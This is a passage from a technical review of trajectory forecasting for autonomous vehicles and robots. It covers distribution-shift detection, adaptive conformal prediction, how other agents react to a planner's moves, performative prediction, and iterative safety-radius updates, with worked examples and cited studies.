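| 0.1% | 0.8% | 18% |

Distribution shift multiplies the risk more when the target miss rate is lower. If forecast errors are 20% larger in deployment, a 10% miss rate doubles, but a 0.1% miss rate rises eightfold.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

If the ego agent could tell that its forecasts had become unreliable, it could slow down or stop. One way to detect this is to treat disagreement within an ensemble of forecasters as a warning. Another is to estimate how common scenes like the current one are in the training data and flag the rare ones.

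*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tested ensembles and a density model on detecting unfamiliar scenes, and both did poorly. It used the Shifts dataset, where the unfamiliar scenes come from two new cities or from rain, sleet and snow. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Two ensembles of five networks reached 50.9% and 52.1%, and the density model reached 56.8%.

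De Vita and colleagues reached 71.0% with a different signal. They trained an extra output stage to forecast the second half of an agent's observed past from the first half. The car has already seen the second half, so it can compute the forecast's loss immediately. Their warning score is the size of this loss's gradient at the network's last layer, which measures how strongly the network's internal representation would have to change to fit what happened. Using the loss itself as the score reached only 51.0%.

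An AUROC of 71% is still low for a car. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes catches only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. The test is also hard to interpret because a scene can be labeled unfamiliar even when its forecast is good. A queue at a red light in Tel Aviv may look just like one in Moscow, and its forecast may be just as good. A detector that didn't flag it would score lower, even though ignoring it was safe.

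A third approach monitors the forecast errors themselves, which the car can measure a few seconds later. A single large error proves little, so the classic change detector, CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(\varepsilon_t)}{f(\varepsilon_t)}\right)$$

Here ε_t is the latest error, f is the density of errors in normal conditions, and g is the density after a shift. Errors that are more likely under g than under f raise the sum C, and the others lower it. When C passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

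CUSUM needs a single description of normal errors, so it is poorly suited to the errors in Guo and Su (2025), *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, which form a low-error cluster and a high-error cluster. Even without any shift, the high-error cluster's share of cases ranged from 5.9% for one forecaster on US highways to 42.3% for another in Chinese city traffic. A detector tuned to the average of both clusters will raise false alarms in hard traffic and react slowly in easy traffic. Guo and Su's detector first decides which cluster the latest error probably belongs to, then compares it with normal errors in that cluster.

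In simulated runs where the clusters alternated in realistic patterns, this cut the average delay before an alarm by 30% to 40%, for example from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. In another test, the delay was 8.2 steps when the detector knew the distribution of errors after the shift and 12.4 when it did not. The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in both cases, which by the paper's definition means one false alarm about every 29 steps. The simulated runs had more than 2,000 steps between false alarms at a similar delay, so the two tests probably used different thresholds or definitions.

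Guo and Su created their shifts by distorting the recorded paths to cause large forecast errors. These artificial shifts may be easier to detect than real changes. A density model scored 78% and 81% on them, while a model of the same kind scored 56.8% on new cities and weather.

Error monitors work best for shifts that last, such as fog or a new city. At ten steps a second, a delay of 12 steps is 1.2 seconds, more than half of the 2 seconds the car in the running example has to decide whether to brake. The error of a 3-second forecast is also not fully known until 3 seconds later, when the car has already reached the pedestrian. The alarm can still make the car more careful with the next pedestrian. Wang and colleagues also recommend storing flagged scenes so that engineers can add them to the training data.

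### Reweighting or widening the region

If engineers know how the mix of scenes has changed, they can keep the conformal guarantee by weighting the held-out scores. Each score gets the weight w(s) = p_new(s)/p_old(s), which is high for scenes that have become more common. The radius is then the smallest q that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, S_i \le q} w(s_i)}{w(s_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(s_i)} \ge 1-\alpha$$

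where s₀ is the new scene. With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

The tube that contained 20% of paths at school gates and 93.7% elsewhere had 90% coverage when 5% of encounters took place at school gates. If a new route raises that share to 20%, coverage falls to 79%. Weighting each held-out score from a school gate by 20/5 = 4 and every other score by 80/95 ≈ 0.84 widens the tube enough to bring average coverage back to 90%.

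Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, credit this method to Tibshirani and colleagues and give its two requirements. First, people must behave as before in any given scene, so the method cannot correct for changed behavior. Second, engineers must know the density ratio or estimate it very accurately. The method also fails for scenes that the held-out data lack. Once the new scene's weight grows past a share α of the total, no finite radius satisfies the condition.

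Another method, which Gibbs and Candès credit to Cauchois and colleagues, assumes only that the new distribution lies within a certain distance of the old one. Engineers choose a smaller α that keeps the miss rate within the target even for the worst distribution within that distance. The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If the total variation is at most 5%, the shift can add at most 5 percentage points to the miss rate, so a radius set for a 5% miss rate keeps the actual rate at or below 10%.

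The result depends strongly on how engineers measure the distance between the old and new error distributions. When bell-curve errors grow by 20%, the total variation distance is about 13%. Allowing for every shift of that size would require a region of infinite radius, because 13% already exceeds the 10% target miss rate. If engineers use KL divergence instead, calibrating for a 2.2% miss rate is enough. With either measure, they have to choose the bound before they have seen the new conditions, and the guarantee no longer holds if the shift exceeds that bound.

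### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that needs no advance knowledge of the shift. It keeps adjusting the miss rate used to set the radius:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The target α stays fixed. The error term err_t is 1 if the true position at step t lay outside the region and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next region, and a hit raises α_t slightly. With a large step size γ, the method adapts quickly to a shift, but the radius swings between too wide and too narrow.

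Write m_T for the share of misses over the first T steps. Whatever the data,

$$\lvert m_T - \alpha \rvert \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right)$$

The proof first shows that α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If α_t falls below 0, the region includes all of space, so a miss is impossible and α_t must rise. If α_t exceeds 1, the region is empty, so every step is a miss and α_t must fall. Over T steps, the total change in α_t equals γ times the sum of the differences α − err_t. Since this change is bounded, the average difference must shrink toward zero as T grows.

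Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and the first forecasts all miss.

| Step | α_t | Result | Next α_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | Miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | Miss | −0.035 |
| 4 | −0.035 | Hit (region is all of space) | −0.030 |

After three misses in a row, the region covers all of space, including the car's own lane and every place where it could stop. No path satisfies the constraint, so the planner needs a separate emergency rule, such as braking. Each hit raises α_t by only 0.005, so α_t takes eight steps to rise back above zero. At ten cycles a second, the planner has no permitted path for most of a second, even if the pedestrian has already left the road.

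The region grows only after forecasts have missed. The correction comes one cycle later for forecasts 0.1 seconds ahead, but 3 seconds later for forecasts 3 seconds ahead. By then, the car in the running example has reached the pedestrian, so the correction can protect only people the car meets later.

The bound is also too loose to be of much use for a single encounter. With these settings it equals 19/T, which is 63 percentage points over the 30 cycles before the car reaches the pedestrian. It takes 1,900 cycles, or more than three minutes, to fall to one percentage point. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, falling to one percentage point takes half an hour.

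A method can also meet its target for the average miss rate even if its misses come at the worst moments. A method that predicted a region covering all of space nine times and an empty region the tenth time would miss exactly 10% of the time. More realistically, a car's forecasts could be right nearly every time during an hour on quiet roads and then miss repeatedly at a school gate. The average would still meet the target if the school gate accounted for only a small share of the steps.

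Gibbs and Candès also prove the stronger result that, if the shift is small and the prediction method has a certain simple form, coverage is close to the target at most individual steps. In their experiments on stock-market volatility, coverage for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, averaged over 500 trading days, stayed close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage with a fixed α did not. An investor may be satisfied with that average, because gains on some days can make up for losses on others.

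### Adaptive regions in robot planning

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues applied the method to robots in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning Among Dynamic Agents* (2022). Their planner, which uses hard constraints, reached its goal less often than Guo, Ni and colleagues' penalty-based planner, which also adapts its radii.

The tree planner from Liang and colleagues uses adaptation only when it seems necessary. It collects a batch of recent scores and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of the held-out scores. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, it shuffles blocks of both sets together many times and recomputes the gap. If the real gap is unusually large, the planner stops using the held-out scores and adjusts a scale factor λ instead:

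$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\, e^{\kappa(\text{err}_t - \alpha)}$$

The step size κ serves the same purpose as γ. With κ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a miss makes the threshold 57% larger and a hit makes it 5% smaller. The planner also keeps λ between fixed limits, so the region can never cover all of space.

This limit weakens the guarantee. Liang and colleagues prove that the long-run miss rate stays near α, but they have to assume that some λ within the limits achieves the target, and a severe enough shift would violate this assumption. Their evidence is also thin, because it comes from the demonstration with three moving obstacles, for which they report no collision rate over repeated runs.

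Defenders of adaptive methods can reply that no alternative does better without further assumptions. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that when a shift is unknown and may be large and sudden, the other extensions of conformal prediction no longer apply. The online method still works, but it guarantees only correct average coverage over the whole stream. Gibbs and Candès also say that their bound is close to the best possible just after the start, when the method has no information about the right α_t.

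The reply is correct that if pedestrians may suddenly behave in any way, past errors provide no information about the next one. A region that is certain to contain a pedestrian must then include every place that pedestrian could physically reach.

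## Reaction: when other agents respond to the plan

A *plan-dependent shift* is a change in people's behavior in response to a change in the ego agent's driving. For example, the share of pedestrians who cross at the kerb might rise from 10% to 30% because a robotaxi slows down earlier than the recorded cars did.

The other agents' paths follow a distribution D(π) that depends on the ego agent's policy π, the rule that turns its observations into moves. Recordings of human driving are samples from D(π_human), while a safety claim concerns D(π_planner). Much of the work on planning assumes that these distributions are the same. Yang and colleagues, whose simulated robot crosses a field of 40 obstacles, write that "the agent does not influence the future behavior of the obstacles". They assume this to prevent distribution shift and keep the conformal coverage valid. The assumption achieves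 this in the proof, but it doesn't change how people respond when a real robot approaches. Lindemann and colleagues make the same assumption "at least for now" and relax it later in their survey.

### Seeing a merge and causing one

Suppose a driver wants to merge in front of an oncoming car. In 50 of 100 recorded encounters, the oncoming driver is courteous and always slows down. The merging driver can often tell, perhaps from a small early change in speed, and goes in 45 of these 50. In the other 50, the oncoming driver never slows down, and the merging driver goes in only 5.

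The records contain 50 merges, and the oncoming driver slowed in 45 of them, or 90%. But if a robotaxi merged in all 100 encounters, only 50% of the drivers would slow. The rates differ because human drivers merged mostly when the other driver was going to slow anyway, and their merging did not make anyone slow down.

A forecaster can therefore answer three different questions. An *unconditional* forecast, p(y | s), uses only the scene s so far. A *conditional* forecast, p(y | s, x), also treats the ego agent's path x as something observed. An *interventional* forecast, p(y | s, do(x)), gives what happens if the planner imposes x whatever the others are like. If u is the other driver's hidden type, the last two are

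$$p(y \mid s, x) = \sum_u p(u \mid s, x)\, p(y \mid s, x, u)$$

$$p(y \mid s, do(x)) = \sum_u p(u \mid s)\, p(y \mid s, x, u)$$

The two forecasts differ only in the weights on the types. The conditional forecast gives the courteous type a weight of 90%, because seeing a merge is evidence that the driver is courteous. If the merge is imposed, the weight stays at 50%, since imposing it provides no evidence about the driver.

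In this example, the unconditional forecast happens to be right because merging has no effect on anyone. If 40% of the discourteous drivers slowed down when someone merged in front of them, all three forecasts would differ.

| Forecast that the oncoming driver slows | Merging has no effect | 40% of discourteous drivers slow for a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 50% | 52% |
| Conditional on a merge | 90% | 94% |
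| Interventional | 50% | 70% |

The planner is too cautious when it uses the unconditional forecast, which misses most of the plan's actual effect on other agents, and takes too much risk when it uses the conditional forecast, which overestimates that effect.

The gap disappears if the forecaster's input includes everything that guided the human drivers. For example, if they relied on a small change in speed and the input includes it, the scene s already identifies the type, so observing the merge adds no information about it. The gap remains if they relied on something the sensors miss, such as a nod. Engineers could also measure the interventional probability directly by having the car merge at random, but on a public road that means pulling out in front of drivers who won't slow.

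### What conditional forecasters achieve

Most forecasters are still unconditional, according to *INTERACT* (2026). Conditioning usually improves accuracy on recordings. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), from Waymo, it reduced forecast errors by about 10%. According to the paper, such a model cannot distinguish correlation from causation. For example, a traffic light can cause two drivers to move at once. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a forecaster that received the ego car's path at an early stage of the network beat an unconditional forecaster, but one that received it at a late stage did worse than the unconditional forecaster.

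These tests condition on the path the ego car actually took, so they don't show how accurate the forecast would be for the other paths a planner considers.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, identified another way for conditional forecasts to mislead, which needs no hidden types. A forecaster that receives the whole planned path can use the ego car's position at 5 seconds to predict what another driver does at 1 second. In the recordings this helps, because the ego driver's later moves were partly a response to the other driver's earlier ones. But a real driver cannot see the plan and reacts only to what the car has done so far. If there are no hidden types, a correct interventional forecast therefore uses only the part of the plan already carried out at each step:

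$$p(y_{1:T} \mid s, do(x_{1:T})) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid s,\, y_{<t},\, x_{<t})$$

The researchers showed the effect in a simulation with two cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 m/s. The robot car accelerates hard from 5 m/s to 10 m/s, so that both would reach the crossing point within about 0.1 seconds of each other. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers imposed the same acceleration in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes failed to yield, and otherwise braked much later than forecast. The conditional forecast was wrong because, in the underlying traffic model, a car in the robot's position would rarely keep accelerating unless the other had already given way.

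They then looked for the same leak in Trajectron++, a forecaster that can take the ego car's planned path as input. They split the 6-second plan into three 2-second segments and measured how much each one improved the forecast for the first 2 seconds. The second and third segments should have contributed nothing, but together they accounted for 39% of the reduction in average displacement error. After the researchers blocked the input that carried the leak, this share fell to almost zero.

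| Trajectron++ on nuScenes | minADE | minFDE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ego car's path | 1.73 m | 4.02 m | 1.86 |
| With the path, leak open | 1.61 m | 3.76 m | 1.61 |
| With the path, leak blocked | 1.61 m | 3.72 m | 1.77 |

Lower is better in every column. The leaking version has by far the best likelihood, so a benchmark that ranks forecasters by likelihood would put it first even though it is less safe to plan with. Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks admit only forecasters that pass the leak test. The practical harm is unknown, because the reductions in displacement error over the first 2 seconds averaged only about 2 cm and the study included no driving. Strong interactions are rare in recorded traffic, so an average over all scenes may hide large errors in a few of them.

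One way to prevent the leak is to have a model generate all agents' movements step by step while overriding the ego agent's. *INTERACT* does this with an existing forecaster, SMART, without retraining it. In one example, *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) made one simulated car brake for 5 seconds. A second car then got farther, which let a third set off earlier, and the rest drove much as before.

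*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) conditions forecasts on a rough intention, such as a left turn inferred from a turn signal, instead of an exact path. This should leak less information about the future into the forecasts, because other drivers can see the signal too.

Step-by-step generation does not solve the problem of hidden types. Once the simulated car merges, the model generates a driver who slows down, because 90% of recorded drivers slowed down in that situation. A planner can also propose paths unlike any in the data. Tang and colleagues recommend a detector for such plans, so that the planner cannot exploit forecasts unsupported by the recordings.

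### Ignoring reaction: the freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) traced the freezing robot problem to planners that don't expect people to cooperate with the robot. People make room for each other, which lets them get through crowds where such a robot would freeze.

A simpler explanation would be that the forecasts are too vague. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better forecasts of each individual would not solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows exactly which tracks y¹, …, yⁿ the n people will follow. Its expected cost is then simply the cost of its path x against those tracks, and the best it can do is

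$$\min_x\; c(x,\, y^1, \dots, y^n)$$

As n grows, the tracks fill the available floor and this minimum rises without limit. Uncertainty raises it further. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder toward the robot are enough to force it into a long detour, even if they would let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

In this argument, "perfect prediction" means only that the robot knows where people will go. Their tracks are fixed, so it doesn't know how they would move if it went somewhere else. A perfect interventional forecast would include the gap that opens when the robot approaches.

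Trautman therefore forecasts the robot and the people together. The model starts with a separate forecast for each agent, including the robot on its way to its goal, and multiplies them by a factor that penalizes closeness:

$$p(x, y^1, \dots, y^n \mid z) \propto p(x \mid z) \prod_{i} p(y^i \mid z) \prod_{\text{pairs}} \prod_{\tau} \left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_\tau^2 / 2h^2}\right)$$

Here z stands for the observations so far and d_τ is the distance between two agents at time τ. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the agents are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at distance 3h. In many cases, everyone bends their path a little in the most likely combination of paths. The robot follows its own path from that combination.

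The test consisted of 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, among real people who could react to the robot. At close to one person per square meter, the best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as a person operating the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square meter. This is strong evidence that ignoring people's reactions can reduce safety as well as waste time, at least for a slow robot that people can easily step around.

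Stopping can also make the crowd harder to cross. In an account of Trautman's work, Caltech reports that people in the dining hall generally ignored the robot when it moved with purpose but began to harass it once it paused. A crowd could then gather and keep the robot from setting off again, and some people even tried to force it into a corner. These are informal observations of a small robot, and they don't establish whether pedestrians take advantage of a cautious robotaxi. Pedestrians may be warier of a car because it can injure them.

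### Relying on reaction: pushing in

A planner can make the opposite mistake and assume that others will adapt to whatever it does. Trautman considered a forecast conditioned on the robot's path, in which everyone gives way, and rejected it because it implies that the robot fully controls the crowd. A robot that relied on this forecast would be overaggressive and potentially dangerous.

Suppose a planner merges whenever the forecast chance that the other driver slows is at least 85%. With the conditional forecast of 90%, it merges in all 100 encounters of the first example and meets 50 drivers who don't slow, while the human drivers met 5. Merging even slightly more often than the human drivers is also risky, because the additional merges all come from the 50 encounters in which the humans held back. Only 5 of those involve a courteous driver, so the true chance that the other driver slows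 is 10%, while the forecast is still 90%. A Google test car made a similar mistake in 2016, when it pulled out in front of a bus that its software predicted would yield.

In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019), the planner estimates how much it can influence another driver. It predicts what the driver would do if the ego car were absent and attributes any difference from that prediction to the ego car. According to the paper, however, a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead. In that case, the planner would overestimate its influence and might rely on that influence again when the road ahead is clear.

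The joint model also predicts cooperation, but Trautman argues that observations eventually correct this prediction. As the robot gets closer to someone who isn't making room, the forecast changes and the robot goes around. This works as long as the robot gets the evidence while it can still change course. Before committing to a merge, a car can sometimes get this evidence by edging toward the lane line and waiting to see if the other driver slows.

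*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) combines a conditional forecaster with a game against the human. The robot uses its expected influence on the human to reach its goal faster, but follows a policy designed to stay safe with any person. The robot's safety still depends on how well the forecaster captures what people might do.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

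When a company retrains its forecaster on data from its own fleet, the new data reflect how people reacted to the old forecaster. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) develops a general theory of such feedback. In one example, a bank forecasts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the forecaster's parameters, ℓ its loss and D(θ) the distribution of cases that arises once the forecaster is in use. The *performative risk* is the average loss on those cases:

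$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

A forecaster is *optimal* if it minimizes this risk. It is *stable* if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same forecaster:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Suppose the car slows down more when the forecast chance q of a crossing is higher, and pedestrians take this as an invitation, so that a share 0.08 + 0.6q of them cross. The first forecaster, trained on human driving, predicts 10%, but when the car uses it, 14% cross. Retraining raises the forecast to 14%, which raises the share who cross to 16.4%. The next round raises it to 17.8%, and with further retraining both the forecast and the share settle at 20%. This forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, but some of the crossings it predicts happen only because of the forecast.

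Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining settles down like this. The distribution must not change too fast with the parameters, so that for some constant ε

$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must also be γ-strongly convex (curved at least as much as a parabola of curvature γ) and β-smooth (its slope changes at a rate of at most β). If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, the pedestrian example has γ = β = 2 and ε = 0.6, so the gap to the stable point of 20% shrinks from 10 points to 6 and then to 3.6.

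Real planners can easily violate the first condition. Under a chance constraint of 1%, the car keeps its speed when the forecast is 0.9% and slows when it is 1.1%, so a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in behavior. Retraining then has two possible problems.

| Share who cross if the car holds speed | Share who cross if it slows | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | Two stable forecasts, 0.5% and 20% |
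| 2% | 0.5% | No stable forecast; it alternates between 2% and 0.5% |

In the first row, the forecasts are self-fulfilling. Both pass a calibration test, and the starting data determine which one the company ends up with. In the second row, pedestrians wave a slowing car through, so the forecasts are self-defeating, meaning that each one leads to behavior that makes it wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

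The conditions on the loss are also unrealistic for large forecasters, because a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory so that the distribution depends on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. The basic framework also assumes that the same forecaster always leads to the same distribution. People who learn over months how robotaxis behave would violate that assumption.

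Even when retraining converges, the stable forecaster may be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the pedestrian example this bound is 1.2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable point can even maximize performative risk.

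However, the optimal forecaster may be less safe than the stable one. The stable forecast of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. A forecast of 0% has the lowest possible error, 0.08, because the car then never slows and only 8% of pedestrians cross, but those 8% step in front of a car that won't slow down for them. Performative risk measures how predictable people are, so a company that minimized it without counting collisions could end up with a car that intimidates pedestrians into waiting.

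### Does fast replanning make up for it?

One practical argument for ignoring reaction is that planners replan many times a second, so they soon detect any reaction and can respond to it. Trautman describes earlier planners that, for this reason, kept the forecast uncertainty as small as the sensor noise.

The defense is sound for short forecasts. If another driver unexpectedly brakes at 3 m/s², the car is only 1.5 cm behind its forecast position after 0.1 seconds, but 13.5 m behind after 3 seconds. A planner that can undo its last move at any time needs only the short forecast. A slow robot with space around it can do this, and so, probably, can a car in most driving on quiet roads.

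In a merge, however, replanning may not correct the forecast in time. Suppose the ego car can pull back only during the first second, and the other driver takes about a second to respond. The planner runs ten times in that second, but it repeats the same forecast because the driver hasn't reacted yet. By the time the driver's response is observable, the car is already in the lane. Replanning also doesn't free a frozen robot, because each new plan is based on the same forecast that nobody will make room, so the robot never makes the move that would prompt them to.

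Fast replanning also changes the driver behavior it is meant to track. A car that starts, brakes and starts again gives other drivers signals that human drivers rarely give, so the recordings contain few examples of how people respond to those signals. A conformal radius measured on those recordings has no guaranteed coverage for such encounters, however often the car replans.

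## Safety guarantees when other agents react

A conformal safety radius is hard to set when people react to the car, because the radius affects how they move. A larger radius makes the planner keep farther from a pedestrian's forecast path. The pedestrian may respond by walking differently, which changes the forecast errors and therefore the radius the car needs.

Measuring the errors again after each change does not solve the problem. Suppose pedestrians step aside when a car comes close. With a radius of 2 m, the car stays far enough away that pedestrians hardly change course, and a 1 m radius would have covered 90% of their paths. If engineers then reduce the radius to 1 m, the car drives closer, pedestrians step aside more, and 1 m covers fewer than 90% of the new paths.

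### Updating the radius step by step

The method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds an allowance for other agents' reactions before it changes the plan. It works in *episodes*, batches of runs with the same plan.

1. Choose a radius r that is large enough to be safe, and compute the best plan for it.

2. Carry out this plan n times. In each run, record the largest distance between the forecast path and the true one.

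3. Take a high quantile q of these distances. This is the radius that the current plan needed.

4. Calculate the next radius r′ from q and the allowance.

5. Compute the plan for r′ and start again.

The allowance rests on two bounds. Write u for the control inputs of the old plan and u′ for those of the new one. If the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, faced both plans, the two resulting paths y may differ by at most β per unit of change in the plan:

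$$\max_t \lVert y_t(u') - y_t(u) \rVert \le \beta\, \max_t \lVert u'_t - u_t \rVert$$

The plan itself may change by at most L per meter of change in the radius:

$$\max_t \lVert u'_t - u_t \rVert \le L\, \lvert r' - r \rvert$$

If a pedestrian's path moves by some distance, the forecast error grows by at most that distance. With κ = βL, a one-meter change in the radius can therefore add at most κ meters to the error, and the new radius is large enough if

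$$r' \ge q + \kappa\, \lvert r' - r \rvert$$

The unknown r′ appears on both sides, but the smallest solution is easy to find. If q ≤ r, the radius can shrink, so |r′ − r| = r − r′ and

$$r' = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}$$

If q > r, the radius has to grow, so |r′ − r| = r′ − r and

$$r' = \frac{q - \kappa r}{1 - \kappa}$$

If κ = 0.2, r = 2 m and q = 1 m, the new radius is (1 + 0.4)/1.2 ≈ 1.17 m. The extra 0.17 m covers other agents' reaction to a plan that brings the car closer. With the same κ but r = 1 m and q = 1.5 m, the new radius is (1.5 − 0.2)/0.8 ≈ 1.63 m, which is above the measured 1.5 m. The radius can grow to cover the error only if κ is below 1. Otherwise, each meter added to the radius could add at least another meter of error, and the radius would never be large enough.

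Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved that the next plan keeps the safety distance with probability at least 1 − α, as long as the planner finds a path for the new radius. The guarantee holds after every update, even while the radius is still changing. As in ordinary conformal prediction, they use a higher quantile to guard against an unlucky batch of runs. With 1,000 runs, a 90% target and 95% confidence, q is the 93.9% quantile.

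The 95% confidence applies to one update at a time. Over 20 updates, the 5% chances of an unlucky batch could add up to 100%. Engineers can fix this by lowering the allowed chance to 0.25% per update, which only doubles the minimum batch, from 150 runs to 300.

Lower miss rates require more runs. For a miss rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.5 million runs per episode. An exact binomial rule would reduce this to about 3,000. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses this rule in a version for robot teams.

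### A car and a pedestrian

In the first experiment, a simulated pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and moved away from the car at up to an additional 1 m/s, depending on how close it was. The forecaster was designed to ignore this reaction. Each run lasted 5 seconds, and the car had to stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian. The target was 90%, with 1,000 runs per episode.

With the allowance, the radius shrank from its conservative starting value and settled near 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target. When the radius was recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes but recovered once the radius stopped changing. Two methods that calibrated only once kept a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to almost zero.

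Coverage collapsed so completely partly because the simulated pedestrians moved almost identically. By the end of a run, random movement had spread their positions by only about 11 cm in each direction. The two radii differ by about twice that, so a plan that pushed one pedestrian out of the tube pushed out almost all of them. Real pedestrians vary more, so the same average shift would probably reduce coverage less abruptly.

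Coverage fell to nearly zero because the pedestrians moved away from the car and out of the tube, so many of them were probably farther from the car than forecast. The experiment shows that a one-time calibration can lose its guarantee entirely, but it is weak evidence about collisions. The same loss of coverage would be more dangerous if pedestrians responded to a slowing car by crossing in front of it.

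### A quadcopter among five others

The second experiment used a simulated quadcopter that flew among five others, with κ set to 0.6 and 200 runs per episode. The radius started at 8 m. The first batch gave q ≈ 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the radius was 1.02 m. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the smaller radius let the quadcopter make more progress toward its goal.

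Every method stayed collision-free, including those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters' training. The quadcopters had trained together under a shared collision-avoiding policy that assumed cautious behavior from everyone, so they reacted little when the ego agent's plan changed. This explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment hardly tests the allowance. Each episode also had only 100 evaluation runs, and zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%.

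The guarantee is also weaker because the researchers calculated a 90% radius for each of the five quadcopters and used the largest. Each quadcopter then stays inside its tube with 90% probability, but the chance that at least one leaves could be as high as 50%. Coverage was probably better than that because the correction for small batches is large. With 200 runs, q is the 198th smallest error, close to a 99% quantile.

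### When reactions jump

The method assumes that a small change in the plan causes a small change in each person's path. Decisions to yield or go often violate this assumption. A pedestrian might wait if the car will arrive in 3.0 seconds but cross if it will arrive in 3.1. At 1.4 m/s, that decision changes their position by 4.2 m after 3 seconds. Two plans on either side of the pedestrian's threshold can be arbitrarily similar and still cause this difference, so no finite β can bound the ratio of reaction to plan change. The simulated pedestrian in the car experiment could not switch abruptly like this, because its reaction depended smoothly on distance.

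Across a population, the change may still be gradual. If people have different thresholds, the share who cross might rise from 8% to 9% when the car slows slightly. Engineers could then bound the share of people who change their decision instead of the distance each person moves. If a new plan changes at most 3% of decisions and everyone else walks as before, a radius with a 7% miss rate under the old plan has at most a 10% miss rate under the new one. However, finding that 3% bound requires data on how people respond to plans the car has not yet tried.

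A planner's control inputs can also change abruptly. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the bound L for convex planning problems with a single best solution. Staying outside a circle is not a convex constraint, since the car can pass on either side. As the radius grows, the best plan may switch from passing in front of the pedestrian to passing behind.

Even for smooth reactions, the theoretical value of β can be too large to use, because it grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In the car experiment, the formula gives about 190 m of pedestrian movement for each 1 m/s of change in the car's velocity, even if the car and pedestrian never come within 0.8 m of each other. But the pedestrian's reaction speed is at most 1 m/s in any direction, so two paths with the same random movements can differ by at most 10 m after 5 seconds.

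Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating β and L from data. Engineers try a range of radii, measure how much the plans and paths change between them, and use the steepest change. This gives more practical numbers, but the estimate can miss a jump that occurs between two tested radii or only in a rare type of person. If it does, the safety guarantee fails without any visible error in the calculation.

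### The first radius and convergence

The first radius has to be safe before there is any data on how people react to the plan it produces. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the ego agent might follow. In a narrow street, such a radius may leave the planner with no path. The proof for later updates does not require the earlier radius to be safe, so a bad first choice endangers only the people in the first episode, though 1,000 runs in that episode could still involve many people.

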